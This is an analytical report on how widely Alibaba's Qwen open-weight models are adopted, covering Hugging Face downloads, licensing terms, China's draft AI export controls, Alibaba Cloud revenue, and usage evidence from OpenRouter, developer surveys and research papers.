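The Qwen2.5 series had three repositories for every trained model, and Qwen3.6 had two. If those ratios are typical, the 460 releases contain between 150 and 230 separately trained models. That is still a large number, but the number of releases is a poor measure of how much original work Alibaba has done.

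Publishing several versions doesn't automatically multiply the download count, since most people need only one. It does affect where they get it. In the same snapshot, the 8-bit copies of Qwen3.6 had more monthly downloads than the originals:

| Model | Original | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.45 million | 7.65 million |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.33 million | 5.69 million |

If Alibaba had not released its own 8-bit copies, many of these developers would have used copies from Unsloth or another account, and those downloads would probably not have counted toward Hugging Face's total for Qwen. The four repositories together had 25 million downloads in a month, about 9% of Qwen's monthly average for January to July.

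Alibaba's own copies of its models can also count as derivatives. For example, Qwen names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the base model of its 4-bit version. A few hundred entries like this would hardly change Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives.

### Why a wide range of sizes raises downloads

The smallest models suit automated testing. The software company in the earlier example loads a model 600 times a day just to check that its product works. At 16 bits per parameter, it would read about 1 terabyte a day with a 0.8-billion-parameter model and about 32 terabytes with a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model would also require a much more expensive graphics card in each test machine.

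People can also use small models on hardware that can't run larger ones. Product Hunt's *Qwen3* launch page recommends the 0.8- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 for phones and other edge devices, which run the model themselves instead of contacting a data centre.

A developer who outgrows a small Qwen model can usually move to a larger one in the same family, which theCUBE Research counts among Qwen's advantages. Models in the same generation have much in common. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, both have a vocabulary of 248,320 entries and repeat the same pattern of layers, according to their model cards, although the larger one is about ninety times the size. Software that supports one therefore needs fewer changes to support the other. Moving to Gemma or Llama might mean rewriting prompts, rechecking results and reading another licence.

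Unlike Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax release almost no models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 1 trillion parameters. Download counts are weak evidence of whether models this large are good or even popular.

Qwen's weak position above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek leads in Lambert and Brand's data, supports this explanation. Qwen's overall lead comes from sizes in which some of its Chinese rivals offer very few models.

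Qwen's wide range of sizes explains its lead over Google and Meta less well, since both have published small models for years. Llama fell behind partly because Meta had stopped updating it by the start of 2026. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 and developers adopted it, but by then many programs were already loading Qwen's older small models every day. Alibaba's frequent releases and simple licences probably contributed more to this lead than the number of sizes.

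### The two Qwen3.8 models

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on 12 August 2026. It was the first open-weight model from Alibaba's Max class, the most capable tier it sells. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B two days later.

The larger model is a mixture of experts with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Each token passes through 10 of 512 experts and one that all tokens share. vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide to running the model, recommends 24 of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips for the 16-bit version. Nvidia's 4-bit format reduces this to eight, still far beyond the means of a hobbyist or a small company.

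The open weights lack some features of Alibaba's paid service, Qwen3.8-Max. The open version accepts only text and always reasons before answering, while the paid service also reads images, can answer directly and comes with built-in tools. The paid service handles up to 1 million tokens at once by default, compared with about 262,000 for the open version unless the user extends it. In February, Qwen similarly described Qwen3.5-Plus as its 397-billion-parameter model in hosted form, with extra features.

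According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the model Alibaba gave away ranked fifth overall and second among open models on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Qwen3.8-27B matters more for downloads. It reads images and video, and once quantised it runs on a consumer graphics card. It became the most-liked model on the Hub on 16 September, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face’s Most-Liked Ranking* (2026). Alibaba published its scores next to those of Muse-Glimmer-30B, Meta's new open model of about the same size, and Qwen3.7-Plus, a closed model that Alibaba had launched in June:

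| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 73.0 | 51.7 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 61.7 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 84.3 | 65.9 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.2 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 30.8 | 22.0 | 34.7 |

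The figures come from Alibaba, and eWeek cites a warning from MLQ.ai that the company hasn't published a complete comparison under identical conditions. Qwen3.8-27B leads Meta's model by enough that it is probably better for programming. It also beats Qwen3.7-Plus on the three practical tests, though not on the two academic ones. Two months after Alibaba began charging for Qwen3.7-Plus, developers could download a model that was better for many jobs and run it themselves.

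### Licences

Chinese developers mostly release models under standard licences that allow almost any use. Of the 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 59% had an Apache 2.0 licence and 22% an MIT licence, according to eWeek. About 34 had other terms, but hardly any of the 178 prohibited commercial use. American licences were more mixed. Meta, for example, has used custom terms for Llama and an Apache licence for Muse-Glimmer-30B.

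A standard licence saves a company time because its lawyers have probably approved the same text before. They would have to review a custom licence, and review it again whenever the developer changed it.

Under Alibaba Cloud's older *Qwen License Agreement*, a company needed Alibaba's permission if its product had more than 100 million monthly users. Most of the Qwen2.5 models came under Apache 2.0, but the 3- and 72-billion-parameter versions required special arrangements for commercial use, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*. In July 2025, Willison wrote that Qwen's models were all under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba used the same licence for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in February 2026.

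Alibaba again used different licences within one generation for Qwen3.8, releasing Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B under a custom licence, the Qwen3.8-Max License. eWeek reports that businesses offering "model as a service", which means selling others access to the model, or an "AI work assistant" need a separate licence from Alibaba once their total revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve consecutive months.

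According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), model as a service covers any arrangement in which outsiders run or fine-tune the model while the provider controls the inputs or parameters. The licence has no geographic limits. Companies of any size may use the model internally, and some single-purpose and non-productivity tools are exempt.

A bank with billions in revenue could therefore run the model for its own staff without asking Alibaba, but a hosting company with $60 million in revenue would need a separate agreement to sell access to it, even if very little of that revenue came from Qwen. Forkast describes the new arrangement as a revenue share, in which Alibaba receives part of what large commercial users earn.

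eWeek argues that the smaller model draws developers in and the larger one ensures that every truly successful company eventually pays. This goes too far, because most successful companies neither host models for others nor sell AI assistants. The clause is aimed at firms that could undercut Alibaba's own cloud service with Alibaba's own model.

Forkast presents the licence as a departure from the Apache era, which is fair in that the largest open Qwen model used to be under Apache 2.0 and no longer is. But nobody lost a right they had, since earlier Max models couldn't be downloaded at all. The licence should also have very little effect on Qwen's download count, because so few people can run a model of this size.

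Other Chinese developers have also tightened their terms. Willison noted in 2025 that Moonshot's modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, while Z.ai still used the standard MIT licence. By September 2026 Z.ai had its own licence for GLM-5.3, according to Interconnects' Artifacts Hub. Hugging Face also noticed stricter terms on some recent large models. So far the restrictions apply mainly to the biggest models, which cost the most to train and are the most useful to rival hosting companies.

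### Models Alibaba kept closed

Alibaba released its main Qwen3.7 models, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.7-Plus, without open weights. *Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus supports text, video and imagery inputs at low cost* (2026) called this a big departure from a strategy of releasing powerful open models. Alibaba had always sold some models only as a service, including Qwen Plus and Qwen Turbo alongside Qwen2.5, but Qwen3.7 was unusual in having no open models in its main series.

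Qwen's list of releases has no entries between Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and the first Qwen3.8 model on 12 August, a gap of 112 days. About a hundred of those days fell within Hugging Face's count for January to July, in which Qwen still had nearly five times Google's downloads. A pause of a few months evidently does little harm to downloads while existing software keeps loading the older models. It might do more harm to new derivatives, which depend on developers choosing Qwen again for each project.

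Qwen3.8 ended the pause, but Alibaba's policy is still hard to predict. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, as 华尔街见闻 reported, and opened the weights nine days later. By 5 December, it had not opened the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it had launched nearly three weeks earlier.

Alibaba also reorganised the people who make these decisions. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) places the AI model labs, the consumer Qwen app and QwenWork, an AI agent for businesses, in a new division called AI Labs and Applications. The labs were previously part of a miscellaneous group called "All Others". Investors can now see the division's losses each quarter, which could strengthen the case for charging for more models. However, the announcement mentions no change in release policy and presents the opening of Qwen3.8-Max's weights as an achievement.

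### New American models

Alibaba has more American competition than it did a year ago. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that a major US lab returned to releasing open-weight models between the report's July and September editions. The lab was presumably Meta, whose Muse-Glimmer-30B was available by the time Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and eWeek reports that the company is openly trying to catch up with China on open-weight models.

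Nvidia and Meta could both remain serious competitors for a long time. Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on, so it benefits from open models even if it never charges for one. Meta has also removed one of the main reasons to prefer Qwen to Llama by using an Apache licence.

Muse-Glimmer-30B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning each had fewer than 2.5 million downloads in Hugging Face's autumn review, while each of the four Qwen3.6 repositories had more than 5 million in one month. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the American models were newer. But to threaten Qwen's total, Meta and Nvidia would probably also need to offer very small models that developers build into their software, and keep updating them for years.

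### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could also limit what Alibaba releases. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, described China as having gone "all in" on open AI. According to the paper, wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. But by August, Forkast was reporting signals from China's commerce ministry that it might restrict exports of AI technology.

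The ministry published a draft on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it wouldn't affect the Qwen weights already on the Hub. The ministry proposes a simplified licensing procedure for new open-source exports. It says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

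ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft rules don't cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or API. If the final rules keep this exception, Alibaba could sell access to a restricted model abroad without an export licence but would need one to publish the same model's weights. Even a simple licensing procedure could delay a launch, and the ministry could refuse the licence. Alibaba already has commercial reasons to keep the weights of its best models closed, and the licence requirement would add a legal one.

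Smaller models seem less likely to be affected. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B seven weeks after the draft came out, and models of that size or smaller account for most of Qwen's downloads. Strict controls on the largest models could therefore cut foreign developers off from the weights of Alibaba's best models while barely changing the download count.

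## How Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud and what it earns

Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights, hoping that some developers who use them will later pay for its cloud services. Its cloud business is profitable and growing quickly. But Alibaba doesn't publish how much of its cloud revenue comes from people who first tried Qwen as a free download, and other causes look large enough to explain most of the growth.

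### From a free model to a cloud bill

In the same August statement that repeated the figure of 3 billion downloads, Alibaba wrote that its open-source strategy was "turning ecosystem adoption into cloud monetization opportunities". In plainer terms, the plan works like this:

1. A developer downloads a small Qwen model for free and builds a prototype.
2. The developer learns how Qwen behaves, writes prompts and tests for it, and perhaps fine-tunes it. Switching to another family would mean redoing some of that work.
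3. The product attracts users and outgrows the developer's own hardware. The developer then rents servers from Alibaba Cloud, or sends requests to Model Studio, its service for running and fine-tuning models.
4. The developer buys storage and databases from Alibaba too, and may upgrade to a closed model such as Qwen4-Max.

Suppose an online shop in Jakarta handles 100,000 customer chats a day, each with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At Qwen4-Max's prices, the shop would pay Alibaba $675 a day, or about $246,000 a year. Its programmers might have downloaded smaller Qwen models thousands of times while testing, but Alibaba would have earned nothing from those downloads.

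The plan is weakest at the third step. If an open Qwen model is good enough, the shop can run it on its own servers or pay another company to host it, and under an Apache licence neither the shop nor the host owes Alibaba anything. Amazon, for example, added Qwen3 models to Bedrock, its model service, in September 2025. Alibaba has limited this only for its largest models, by restricting who may sell access to Qwen3.8-Max and by not releasing Qwen4-Max's weights.

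Alibaba Cloud also sells access to other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Statementdog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August 2026 earnings call on a Taiwanese investment site. An executive said on the call that Alibaba's own models still brought in most of the revenue from model services, but that revenue from other developers' models was "also not small". Gross margins on the two were very similar.

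That is a good reason for a cloud company to welcome open models, but a weaker reason to train them, since Alibaba can earn about the same margin by hosting Kimi. The executive said Alibaba also develops Qwen to keep making models more intelligent and eventually to build AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Executives also believe Alibaba can charge more for computing if it has strong models of its own.

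### Southeast Asia and Africa

Bloomberg's article on the 3 billion downloads credits Alibaba's cloud with extending Qwen's reach. Some evidence from Southeast Asia supports this, but there is very little from Africa.

Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, and opened its third in Malaysia in July 2025. On the August call, an executive said Alibaba ran more data centres than any other Asian cloud provider. A nearby data centre reduces delays and can let a bank or ministry keep its data in the country, which should make paid Qwen services easier to sell.

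The clearest example of Qwen's adoption in Southeast Asia comes from AI Singapore, a national research programme that develops Sea-Lion, a family of language models for the region's languages. AI Singapore had built earlier versions on Llama and Gemma, but in November 2025 it released one built on Qwen3-32B. This didn't depend on Alibaba selling cloud services. AI Singapore started from open weights and published the result, so a developer in Vietnam can use it without an Alibaba Cloud account.

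In South Africa, the technology company BCX agreed in 2022 to sell Alibaba Cloud's services. The agreement gave Alibaba a local sales channel a year before it released the first Qwen weights, but it doesn't show that BCX's customers now use Alibaba Cloud for Qwen.

Alibaba's accounts don't divide cloud revenue by region. Southeast Asia came up on the August call only in connection with online shopping, and Africa didn't come up at all. The 38.1% share of AI cloud services that Alibaba quotes in its June-quarter results, a figure from the research firm Omdia, is for China alone.

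The customers Alibaba describes are mostly Chinese too. In his prepared remarks for the November earnings call, reproduced in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of strong demand from Chinese state-owned enterprises and from companies in manufacturing, cars, robotics and biotechnology. His main example of a partner was Apple, which planned to launch Apple Intelligence features with Qwen built in for users in China in December.

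The public evidence for Qwen's popularity outside China comes mainly from downloads and derivative models, which don't require Alibaba's cloud, though Bloomberg may well be right that the cloud helps Qwen abroad.

### The June and September quarters of 2026

Alibaba reports its cloud business together with T-Head, its chip designer, as AI Cloud and Compute Services. It reports the model labs and the Qwen app under a separate division, AI Labs and Applications.

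Alibaba reports revenue and adjusted EBITA for each division. Adjusted EBITA is roughly operating profit before share-based pay, amortisation of intangible assets, and some unusual items such as large write-downs. The June figures below are from Alibaba Group's August results (2026). The September figures are from three Chinese press reports on the November results: 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*; 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *阿里AI云与算力服务收入约609.73亿元*; and 证券时报 (2026), in *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发*.

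| RMB billion | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 (up 45% in a year) | 61.0 (up 53%) |
| Cloud adjusted EBITA | 5.6 (up 133%) | 8.8 (up 121%) |
| Revenue from AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| AI Labs and Applications revenue | 3.3 (up 16%) | 4.4 (up 51%) |
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 (up 75%) | 50.5 (up 60%) |
| Free cash flow, whole group | −44.7 | −34.5 |

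At the exchange rate in Alibaba's June accounts, RMB 6.8 to the dollar, the cloud division's June revenue was $7.1 billion.

Part of that revenue came from Alibaba itself. Executives said AI-related products made up 35% of the cloud's external revenue in the June quarter, so external revenue must have been about RMB 35 billion. The other RMB 13 billion or so would be sales to the rest of the group, which didn't need free downloads to discover Qwen. Those buyers would include its shopping sites and presumably its AI labs.

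AI Labs and Applications lost RMB 13.9 billion in the June quarter, more than four times its loss a year earlier and well over twice the cloud division's profit. Alibaba attributed the increase to investment in AI capabilities and the cost of running the Qwen app. The loss was smaller than in the March quarter because Alibaba had cut marketing for the app.

The other divisions' results give a rough idea of the loss in September. The group's adjusted EBITA was RMB 32.6 billion, while e-commerce made 38.9 billion and the cloud made 8.8 billion. The rest of the group therefore lost about 15.1 billion, compared with 18.0 billion in June. AI Labs and Applications had accounted for most of the June figure, so its loss probably shrank somewhat, as executives had predicted.

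These losses include spending on a consumer app, closed models, and models that generate music and video, so they don't measure the cost of giving Qwen away. Alibaba would also have to train most of its language models for its own services even if it never published them, and uploading finished weights costs very little. The main cost of publishing them is the revenue Alibaba loses when people run Qwen elsewhere instead of paying Alibaba for it, which doesn't appear in its financial reports.

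The large cash outflow is due more to data centres. Alibaba plans to invest RMB 380 billion over three years and had spent half of that by the end of June. An executive said that spending on AI equipment paid for itself in about three years at current margins. If so, equipment that cost RMB 300 billion brings in about RMB 100 billion a year, enough to add a third more equipment each year without outside cash. Alibaba wants to grow faster than that, so it spends more than it takes in.

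### What model services bring in

Most of what Alibaba calls "AI-related products" has little direct connection to Qwen. The category includes rented computing power as well as model services and AI applications. A carmaker that rents chips to train its own driving software adds to the category's revenue without using any Qwen model.

The closest figure to Qwen's own sales is the annual recurring revenue of Alibaba's model and application services, which include Model Studio. Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month's subscription and usage revenue by twelve. In May 2026, Alibaba Cloud forecast that the figure would pass RMB 10 billion in the June quarter and RMB 30 billion by the end of the year. By August it was above RMB 16 billion, or about $2.4 billion, and executives kept the year-end target.

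August falls in the September quarter, when AI-related products brought in RMB 17.9 billion, an annual rate of about RMB 72 billion. Model and application services, at an annual rate of RMB 16 billion, were therefore about 22% of AI-related revenue. Qwen's share is smaller, because the RMB 16 billion includes other developers' models and probably some applications. Some of Qwen's revenue also comes from closed models, which can't be downloaded.

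In prepared remarks in November, Wu said AI-related products had passed $10 billion in annualized revenue and made up 49% of the cloud's external recurring revenue. Wu didn't update the RMB 16 billion figure or mention the year-end target. The 49% isn't comparable with the 35% from August, which was a share of all external revenue, because the November figure leaves out sales of computing equipment.

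Alibaba may not see selling access to models as its long-term business. On the August call, an analyst asked whether opening Qwen3.8-Max's weights meant that most of the money would be in computing rather than models. The executive who answered thought chips and cloud infrastructure would capture most of the value in the short term. The executive described charging for model use through an API as "a short-term transitional approach" and expected the eventual business to be selling finished products and results, such as research and development done by AI.

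Statementdog doesn't name the speaker, but it was probably Wu, since the analyst was following up on Wu's earlier remarks. The speaker called this a personal opinion and said people inside Alibaba disagreed about it. If that opinion is right, Alibaba risks less by giving models away than a company that depends on API sales would.

### Whether open releases increase cloud revenue

Wu told investors in August that Alibaba believed a thriving open-source ecosystem "drives greater demand for our cloud computing services", but gave no figures to support this. Alibaba doesn't report how many cloud customers started with a downloaded model, how much it earns from hosting or fine-tuning open Qwen models, or how much cloud revenue comes from abroad. Downloads and cloud revenue both rose, but that doesn't show that one increased the other, because almost everything else connected with AI rose too.

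In its June-quarter results, Alibaba Group attributed the cloud's growth to public cloud services, including the growing use of AI-related products, and the higher profit to revenue growth and better efficiency. It did not mention downloads or open models when explaining the growth. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports a similar explanation for the following quarter.

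On the calls, executives named several other causes. AI agents need ordinary processors, storage and databases as well as AI chips. Alibaba has cut back low-margin business, and it avoids paying high prices for other companies' processors by using its own chips. Because computing power is scarce, Alibaba can charge more when customers sign or renew contracts.

The timing doesn't fit the claim well either. The pause in open releases from 22 April to 12 August covered most of the June quarter and nearly half of the September quarter, yet the cloud's external revenue grew faster each quarter. It rose 40% in the March quarter, according to the annual report of Alibaba Group (2026), then 45% in the June quarter and 64% in the September quarter.

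This is weak evidence against the claim, because a developer may take a year to go from a first download to a large cloud bill. Customers who signed up in the summer could have started with Qwen2.5 or Qwen3. Keeping Qwen3.7 closed may even have brought in some revenue, since anyone who wanted the newest Qwen had to pay for it.

The shortage of computing power is a stronger reason for doubt. Wu said in August that demand would continue to exceed supply and that revenue would grow faster as Alibaba added capacity. If Alibaba is already selling nearly all the computing power it has, another thousand developers who learned on Qwen can't add much to its sales this quarter. Those developers may help it charge higher prices, but its sales depend more on how fast it can install chips.

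Open releases could become more important once chips are easier to get, which an executive didn't expect before 2030. Alibaba would then have to compete harder for customers, and developers who already knew Qwen might be cheaper to win. Its target for 2030 is $100 billion a year in external cloud revenue, almost five times the June quarter's annualized figure. Alibaba would struggle to reach that with Chinese customers alone, and foreign developers who use Qwen for free are an obvious group to sell to.

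## Whether downloaded models are used

Hugging Face can count requests for a model's files, but it can't tell whether anybody runs the model. The evidence closest to use comes from services that run models for customers and publish the totals. Developer surveys, research papers, likes and downloads of files made for personal computers provide less direct evidence. Qwen beats Meta on most of these measures, but DeepSeek is far ahead of Qwen in the largest public record of use.

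### Qwen's place on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from dozens of companies through one account and one API. It passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and it publishes how many tokens each model reads and writes.

No Qwen model was among the ten most used in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December 2026:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Tokens in the week (trillion) |
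|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 77.8 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 13.0 |
| 3 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 12.6 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.8 |
| 5 | Hy4 flash | Tencent | 8.6 |
| 6 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 7.4 |
| 7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 5.0 |
| 8 | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 4.6 |
| 9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Nvidia | 4.6 |
| 10 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 3.7 |

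The monthly top ten had no Qwen model either. The new Qwen4-35B-A3B processed 501 billion tokens in its first few days, while DeepSeek's leading model processed 10 trillion in one day.

Qwen was no stronger on OpenRouter around the time of Alibaba's announcement. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed no Qwen model in the top ten for the week to 9 September. Tencent's Hy4 preview was first with 19.7 trillion tokens and GLM 5.3 was tenth with 3.3 trillion, so each Qwen model must have had less than 3.3 trillion, or under about 3% of the week's tokens.

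Qwen had done better in the spring, when Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) put Qwen 3.6 Plus fifth, with 1.1 trillion tokens a week. But Alibaba was offering that model as a free preview at the time, and it isn't one of the Qwen3.6 models whose weights Alibaba released. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence that people use the Qwen models they download.

### The Chinese total for August

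Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of OpenRouter's 69 trillion tokens from 3 to 9 August, according to Open Source For You, which reported the figure alongside Qwen's 3 billion downloads. Totals of this kind can leave Qwen out completely, so the figure is not necessarily further evidence of Qwen's popularity.

News outlets publish a similar figure most weeks. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111.16 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens used from 16 to 22 November, but it counted only the six Chinese models in the top nine. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reported 19.21 trillion for the three American models in the top nine. The other 80 trillion tokens, 38% of the week's use, went to models outside the top nine.

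The September figures seem to come from the same method. The Chinese models in the top nine of OpenRouter's own ranking total 60.3 trillion tokens for the week to 9 September. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gave 61.2 trillion for 7 to 13 September. The periods overlap by only three days, so some difference is to be expected.

If the August figure also covers only the top nine, Chinese models' true share that week was above 49.6%, because some of the remaining tokens would have gone to smaller Chinese models. The figure is good enough evidence that developers use Chinese models heavily, but it doesn't show how much of that use was Qwen's.

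### Tokens and requests

Qwen looks better when OpenRouter counts requests and groups all of a developer's models together. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for the week beginning 2 November, it came sixth:

| Developer | Share of text requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31.8% |
| OpenAI | 19.3% |
| Google | 13.6% |
| Z.ai | 7.4% |
| Anthropic | 5.8% |
| Qwen | 5.7% |

Neither Meta nor Moonshot was among the nine developers named, so each had at most about 2.3%. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the top ten models by tokens that week, while no Qwen model made the top ten.

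Agents probably explain much of the difference. An agent is a program that uses a model to do a task in many steps, and it usually resends all its earlier work to the model at each step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) sorts customers' API keys by how they are used. In October, the average request from an agent-like key had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human-like one. Agent-like keys accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 21% of requests.

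The token ranking therefore mostly reflects which models developers choose for agents. Requests to Qwen models are presumably for shorter tasks, such as sorting a support message or finding the date on an invoice. OpenRouter's token table also ranks each model separately, which puts a family with many models at a disadvantage.

OpenRouter's ranking is also limited to customers who rent models through it. They can switch models by changing a name in their software, so the ranking reacts strongly to prices and free offers. Use of Tencent's Hy4 flash, measured in tokens, fell 65% in the week to 7 December, and the Nvidia model in the table is a free version. The ranking leaves out companies that buy Qwen directly from Alibaba Cloud and people who run it themselves. The small Qwen models that make up most of the downloads are the easiest to run at home.

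Token counts are also a poor guide to how much customers spend. Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but customers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. In software implementation, the task on which customers spent the most, Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%.

*The ATOM Report* argues that the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads from the Hub. Both show the shift from American to Chinese models. The correlation also holds for Meta, whose share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although the OpenRouter data cover only the top ten open models each month.

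Lambert and Brand acknowledge that the Chinese developers rank differently by tokens than by downloads. DeepSeek had as much as 75.6% of these tokens in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026, when Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released the month before. Yet by the spring, Qwen had far more cumulative downloads than DeepSeek. Lambert and Brand describe the two as complementary, because DeepSeek's use is concentrated in a few large models while Qwen's adoption is spread over many sizes. That seems to describe the data better than a strong correlation does.

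### Use on personal computers

GGUF downloads complement OpenRouter data because the format exists mainly for people who run models on their own computers. Qwen GGUF files had about 39.6 million downloads a month on the Hub in 2026, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's. Hugging Face wrote in August that Qwen "leads local inference, followed by Gemma".

Qwen's lead over both rivals is smaller in GGUF downloads than in all downloads. This may be partly because automated tests more often load a model in its original format, so GGUF downloads include fewer repeats. Many people also download GGUF copies of Llama from accounts other than Meta's, and a count by model family includes those copies.

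GGUF download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Because every file counts, someone who tries five versions to find one that fits into memory adds five downloads but may keep only the last. But Ollama has its own model library, and the Hub doesn't count Qwen downloads from there. Neither problem obviously favours Qwen over Gemma, so Qwen is probably the most popular family on personal computers, at least among the models available on the Hub.

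Even so, local use may be small next to use through an API. If each of the 39.6 million monthly downloads eventually led to a million tokens of use, or very roughly 750,000 English words, the total would be about 40 trillion tokens a month. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 326 trillion tokens on OpenRouter alone in the thirty days to 7 December, though most of them probably came from agents rereading their own work.

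### Surveys and companies that use Qwen

Surveys of developers suggest that many who try an open model never build a product with it. In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a report on open AI that drew on a survey of more than 950 developers. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives the number as 1,494 and says the research firm SlashData surveyed them in May. The figures may differ because some of the 1,494 didn't answer the questions about open models.

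Toolradar's *Open-Source AI Caught Up to Within 3% of GPT and Claude* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers used open models in some form, but only 51% shipped them in finished products. If both percentages refer to the same group, about a third of those who used open models had not got past experiments or private use. Toolradar attributes this more to the difficulty of setting up the hardware and software than to the quality of the models.

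Mozilla also found that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of revenue. The usage figure isn't independent of the evidence above, since Carey says that Mozilla's report analysed 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter. It is also out of date for OpenRouter, where the open-weight share rose from 31% in December 2025 to 78% a year later.

In June 2026, open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. This is a partial check on whether downloaded models are used. 龙 also reports that half of the Fortune 500 use Hugging Face to deploy private or open models.

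These figures cover open models as a group, so they don't show whether Qwen leads Google or Meta. daily.dev calls Qwen the most widely deployed language model that organisations host themselves, ahead of Llama. That may well be true, but the claim probably rests on downloads, because private servers don't report which models they run.

Individual cases, such as AI Singapore's Sea-Lion model and Apple's plans for China, are more specific evidence that serious organisations trust Qwen. Apple could bring Qwen to millions of people while adding almost nothing to the Hub's download count. But we can't tell from these cases how common such use is, or whether a similar list for Gemma or Llama would be longer.

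### Mentions in research papers

AI papers still mention Llama more often than Qwen. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report, counted mentions of model names in the titles and abstracts of 277,735 AI papers on arXiv, the main site for sharing research before publication. The papers date from December 2022 to 24 August 2026.

| Family | Share of papers, July to 24 August 2026 |
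|---|---|
| Llama | 1.92% |
| Qwen | 1.30% |
| Gemma | 0.88% |

Llama peaked at 2.66% in the last quarter of 2024. Qwen rose from 0.10% at the start of 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek rose to 1.89% in the months after it released R1 and had settled near 1.1% by early 2026.

Researchers may mention a model they didn't run. Some papers mention Llama only to compare their results with older ones, and a paper can mention several families. Many others report experiments on Qwen but name it only in the main text, which Keenable didn't search. The count also lags behind current use, since a paper that appears in August may describe work from the previous winter.

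Researchers have good reason to keep using an old model. If fifty earlier methods were tested on Llama 3.1, a new method is easier to compare with them when it is tested on the same model. This could keep Llama in abstracts for years after developers have moved to another model. Keenable's figures are therefore better evidence of Qwen's rapid rise than of which models researchers are choosing for new projects now.

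### Likes and downloads

A registered user likes a model by clicking a button on its page, and each account can like it only once. An automated test that raises the download count by hundreds a day therefore adds no likes.

Only one model is among both the Hub's 25 most-downloaded and its 25 most-liked, according to The AI Wire. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months but had 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads. People who install a search tool that loads this model may never learn its name or visit its page. However, anyone can like Moonshot's very large Kimi K3 without owning a machine that could run it.

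Models also get most of their likes in the weeks after release, when people are reading about them, while their downloads build up over years.

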